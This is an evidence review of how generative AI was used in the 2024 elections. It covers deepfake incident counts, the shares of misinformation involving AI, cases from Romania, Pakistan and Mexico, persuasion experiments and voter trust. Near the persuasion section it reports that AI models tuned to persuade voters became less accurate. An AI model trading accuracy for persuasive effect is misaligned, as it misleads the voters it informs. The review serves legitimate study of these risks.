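In the summary of their June 2025 review, Asplund and colleagues write that campaigns used AI mainly for satire and that it proved "less disruptive to elections than feared". They also report that misinformation or disinformation undermined the credibility of politicians or of the electoral process in 43 national elections. Ingrid Bicu, who wrote the chapter on the information environment, explains that these 43 come from the 54 elections that the institute's Global Election Monitor followed, so the share is 80 percent of the monitored elections rather than 58 percent of the year's 74 national elections.

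The figure is also weaker evidence of damage than the summary suggests. Bicu writes that the monitor recorded disinformation narratives in those elections, and refers to attempts to undermine credibility, which can fail. The count includes disinformation made without AI, so it doesn't measure what AI added.

Bicu based the finding about AI on a literature review. For the judgement that AI had little impact on results, the chapter cites research by Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute in London and a Time article published on 30 October 2024, before the United States had voted.

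The chapter is more cautious than the summary. Bicu writes that the satirical uses looked less disruptive "at first glance", but that malign intent is "frequently evident" on closer analysis. Donald Trump, for example, shared AI-generated images of Kamala Harris as a communist dictator. Few people would have taken them for photographs, but they were still an attack on an opponent. Bicu adds that it is too early to know the full effect on elections, because researchers lack data.

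The review's most serious case is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, unexpectedly came first. The court cited manipulation of voters, undeclared campaign funding and a lack of transparency in the use of digital technologies, including AI. But most of the review's account concerns how content spread: through coordinated posts and influencers, and because TikTok and Facebook failed to moderate political advertising. The case therefore supports Casas-Zamora's complaint about ranking algorithms better than it supports the warnings about AI-generated content.

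### Why the counts disagree

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, reports more worrying findings. Its paper *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) counts 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, with at least one in 80 percent of those countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while nearly half had no known source. The panel lists 69 percent of the incidents, or about 148, as "described as having a harmful role".

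According to its press release, IPIE (2025) built its database from media reports, and 69 percent of the incidents "were portrayed" as harmful. Journalists are more likely to write about a cloned voice than about a party that used AI to translate a leaflet, so media reports probably overstate the share that were harmful. The panel also acknowledges that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure.

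The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan used a smaller list, compiled by the magazine WIRED, for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They classified each case by intent. A fake recording of a candidate counted as deceptive, while parody, chatbot errors and openly declared campaign uses did not. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. In one of these, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read typed messages to voters. The other 39 include four financial scams, and without these, 35 of 74 cases were deceptive.

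The two results are compatible because content such as a chatbot's error or a degrading parody can do harm even when nobody meant to deceive.

No list of reported AI uses is a random sample, because fakes that nobody noticed, or that circulated only in private groups, are missing. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, combined two tracking projects and describe their material as uses that "came to public attention". Descriptions of the data can also change as others repeat them. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* refers to the panel's figure as "just 215 instances" of deepfake disinformation, although the panel had counted all reported political uses, including harmless ones.

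An incident count also doesn't measure how much other misleading material was circulating, so we need to know what share of misleading or viral content involved AI. The communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay collected several such estimates in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), a review of the evidence.

| Material examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections | under 1% |
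| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% |
| 1,695 checks by an international fact-checking organisation | 1.35% |
| Content that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
| US election misinformation recorded by a media-literacy group | about 6% |

Fact-checkers choose what to examine and can miss convincing fakes, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. But the estimates are all low, even though they come from different countries and use different methods. The Indian study also covered WhatsApp, which partly answers the objection that researchers look only at public posts.

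Even accounts of the same election differ. Simon and Altay quote a study that found South African voters saw "very little content created by GenAI". But Heinmaa and Schaible (2025) write in *Safeguarding Democracy*, International IDEA's study of seven elections, that AI-generated content "was circulated widely" there. Both accounts describe the material as crude. They may both be right if there were only a few fakes but some spread widely. Heinmaa and Schaible give no figure for how widely the fakes spread.

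### The case that AI's influence was overestimated

Simon and Altay argue that more misinformation has an effect only if people see it and it persuades them. AI lowers the cost of making a message but doesn't give voters more time to read it. Better forgeries also add little, because people who want misinformation already have plenty and often accept a crude fake if it supports what they believe.

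They also draw on research into political persuasion from before generative AI. An analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States estimated that, on average, campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. If well-funded campaigns struggle to persuade people with so much repetition, a single forged clip is unlikely to change many votes.

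Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would probably have appeared as gaps between polls and results. This is good evidence against a large effect, but polls often miss by several points, so it can't do much to rule out a small effect in a close election. They accept this limit, writing that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects" but not subtler ones.

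The reassuring assessments share many of their sources. Bicu cites an earlier article by Simon and Altay, who in turn cite Kapoor and Narayanan. Bicu, Simon and Altay also all rely on the Alan Turing Institute's research and the Time article. Agreement among these assessments is therefore weaker evidence than several independent findings would be.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the scarcity of deceptive deepfakes. It says that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations, whereas the explanations of Simon, Kapoor and Narayanan concentrate on the quality, cost and distribution of fakes. If the study is right, deceptive deepfakes were scarce in 2024 partly because of deterrents that work poorly against people who can stay anonymous, and nearly half of IPIE's incidents had no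 known source.

Fakes can also do harm without changing anyone's vote. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who tracks political deepfakes, said they had seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus" in the United States and at cementing misleading views of candidates. Someone who already dislikes a candidate may dislike them more, which would not show up in the election result but fits Casas-Zamora's warning that AI could worsen polarisation. The same article reports that AI did not drive two of the campaign's biggest false stories, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

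### Pakistan and Mexico

Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison when the country voted in February 2024. Heinmaa and Schaible describe how his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), held virtual rallies at which a synthetic version of Khan gave speeches. The party did not always label its use of AI, but the technology let Khan reach voters from prison against the authorities' wishes.

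Others used AI against the party. The day before the election, they spread AI-generated claims that certain PTI candidates had withdrawn, along with fakes urging a boycott. Simon and Altay's evidence on persuasion has little bearing on this kind of fake, which can work without changing anyone's political opinions. A loyal supporter who believes that the candidate has withdrawn has no reason to vote. The false Biden call in New Hampshire worked in a similar way.

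Heinmaa and Schaible consider social media and AI tools "key" to PTI's emergence as the largest party. But they do not separate the effect of AI from the effects of Khan's popularity and the party's large volunteer network, or estimate how many voters stayed home because of the false withdrawal announcements. Pakistan's election shows that AI can be used both to get around repression and to mislead voters at the last minute, but not how many votes either use changed.

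The two leading candidates in Mexico's June 2024 presidential election were women. Heinmaa and Schaible report fake audio, videos that portrayed candidates as soft on organised crime, and two cases of synthetic pornography that targeted women candidates. A count of incidents would give those two cases no more weight than two memes, although they were sexual abuse of the women targeted and may have given other women a reason not to stand.

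In a separate paper on Brazil and Mexico, International IDEA says that the use of generative AI in elections "remains limited" but calls for safeguards against gender-based violence. Even a small number of fakes can seriously harm the people they depict. But no one has measured how many women stayed out of politics, or left it, because of them. A full estimate would have to separate the effect of the fakes from that of other abuse of women candidates, which began long before AI.

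### Cheaper fakes, more fakes

The first step in Casas-Zamora's argument, that AI makes convincing fakes cheaper and easier to produce, is well supported. How much this matters is less clear. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making each deceptive item in their sample without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. That is far more than the dollar spent on the Biden recording, but any serious campaign or foreign government could afford it. The saving matters more to individuals with little money and to anyone who wants to make hundreds of different fakes.

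The claim about volume has only partial support. AI content was widespread, appearing in about 40 of IPIE's 50 countries, but it was a small part of the misleading material that researchers examined. None of these studies shows that AI increased the total amount of disinformation. Showing that would require comparable measurements from earlier elections. Some forgers may have used AI for fakes that they would otherwise have made by hand.

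### Tailored messages and changed votes

There is little sign that campaigns used AI to write a different message for each voter in 2024. Simon and Altay cite a Democratic-aligned group's report that most campaign teams in the United States used it for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts. In the seven countries they studied, Heinmaa and Schaible found less microtargeting (aiming messages at narrow groups) than they had expected. The microtargeting that did occur often relied on older methods. In Bangladesh, for example, the ruling party trained activists to adapt material to regional attitudes it had found in a 2021 survey.

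Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and found them persuasive, but messages tailored to the reader were not measurably more persuasive than general ones.

Those were single messages, but the larger experiments of December 2025 tested conversations, in which an AI system can answer objections as they arise. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point. The models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also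 tended to make them less accurate.

The same month, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which tested conversations about real candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part roughly two months before the 2024 election. A model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before their 2025 elections, opposition voters moved about ten points.

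These are large effects for political persuasion, and they weaken the argument that AI must fail because advertising mostly fails. But many of the people who moved would still have preferred Trump, only less strongly, so a shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of people changed their vote. The participants had also agreed to talk to an AI system about politics, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to start the conversation. Simon and Altay cite earlier research which found that traditional campaigning was still easier to expand than AI persuasion once the cost of reaching people was included.

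The experiments support the institute's Brussels summary on one point, that bots can change people's political opinions through conversation. They weaken its point about tailored messages, because fitting the message to each recipient adds little to the effect. Neither set of experiments shows that bots changed votes in 2024. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no evidence of a meaningful effect on the results.

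### Trust

The last link, from uncertainty to lower trust in elections, is the hardest to test, because trust changes slowly and for many reasons. Bicu believes AI contributes to a "crisis of trust" by making it hard for voters to tell what is authentic. Heinmaa and Schaible suggest the resulting distrust can also reduce turnout, which fell in most of the countries they studied. But in Bangladesh the main opposition party boycotted the election, which is a much simpler explanation for low turnout.

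Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment that provides some direct evidence. After seeing a deepfake, people trusted all types of media less, even when the researchers had told them the video was fake. But they saw only one short video, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

A much larger analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. Simon and Altay reasonably use this to show that voters are not gullible. It also suggests that the greater danger may be the second harm Casas-Zamora describes, that people stop believing accurate reports. Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Simon and Altay find limited evidence that it works, and doubt that AI gives politicians much advantage over ordinary lying.

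No study has followed the same voters through the 2024 elections to separate AI's effect on trust in elections from the effect of partisan attacks on them. It remains plausible that AI reduces trust, but the evidence from 2024 neither confirms this nor rules it out.

### What 2024 could not test

Few people got their news from AI in 2024. In a survey of six countries that year, 5 percent of respondents said they had used generative AI to get the latest news, and in a larger international survey in 2025 the figure was 7 percent. Persuasion through long conversations with AI therefore had little chance to affect the 2024 elections, however persuasive the models might be in experiments. Munich Security Conference analysts expect the risks to grow as persuasive tools improve and AI content spreads.

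The companies also showed some restraint. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign, and platforms had made commitments on election safety for the year. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told The American Prospect that platforms should renew those commitments (*American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, 2026). Most of the US state laws on political deepfakes that the magazine describes only require political actors to disclose their use of AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, warned that lawmakers would be "addressing yesterday's problems" because technology is moving so fast.
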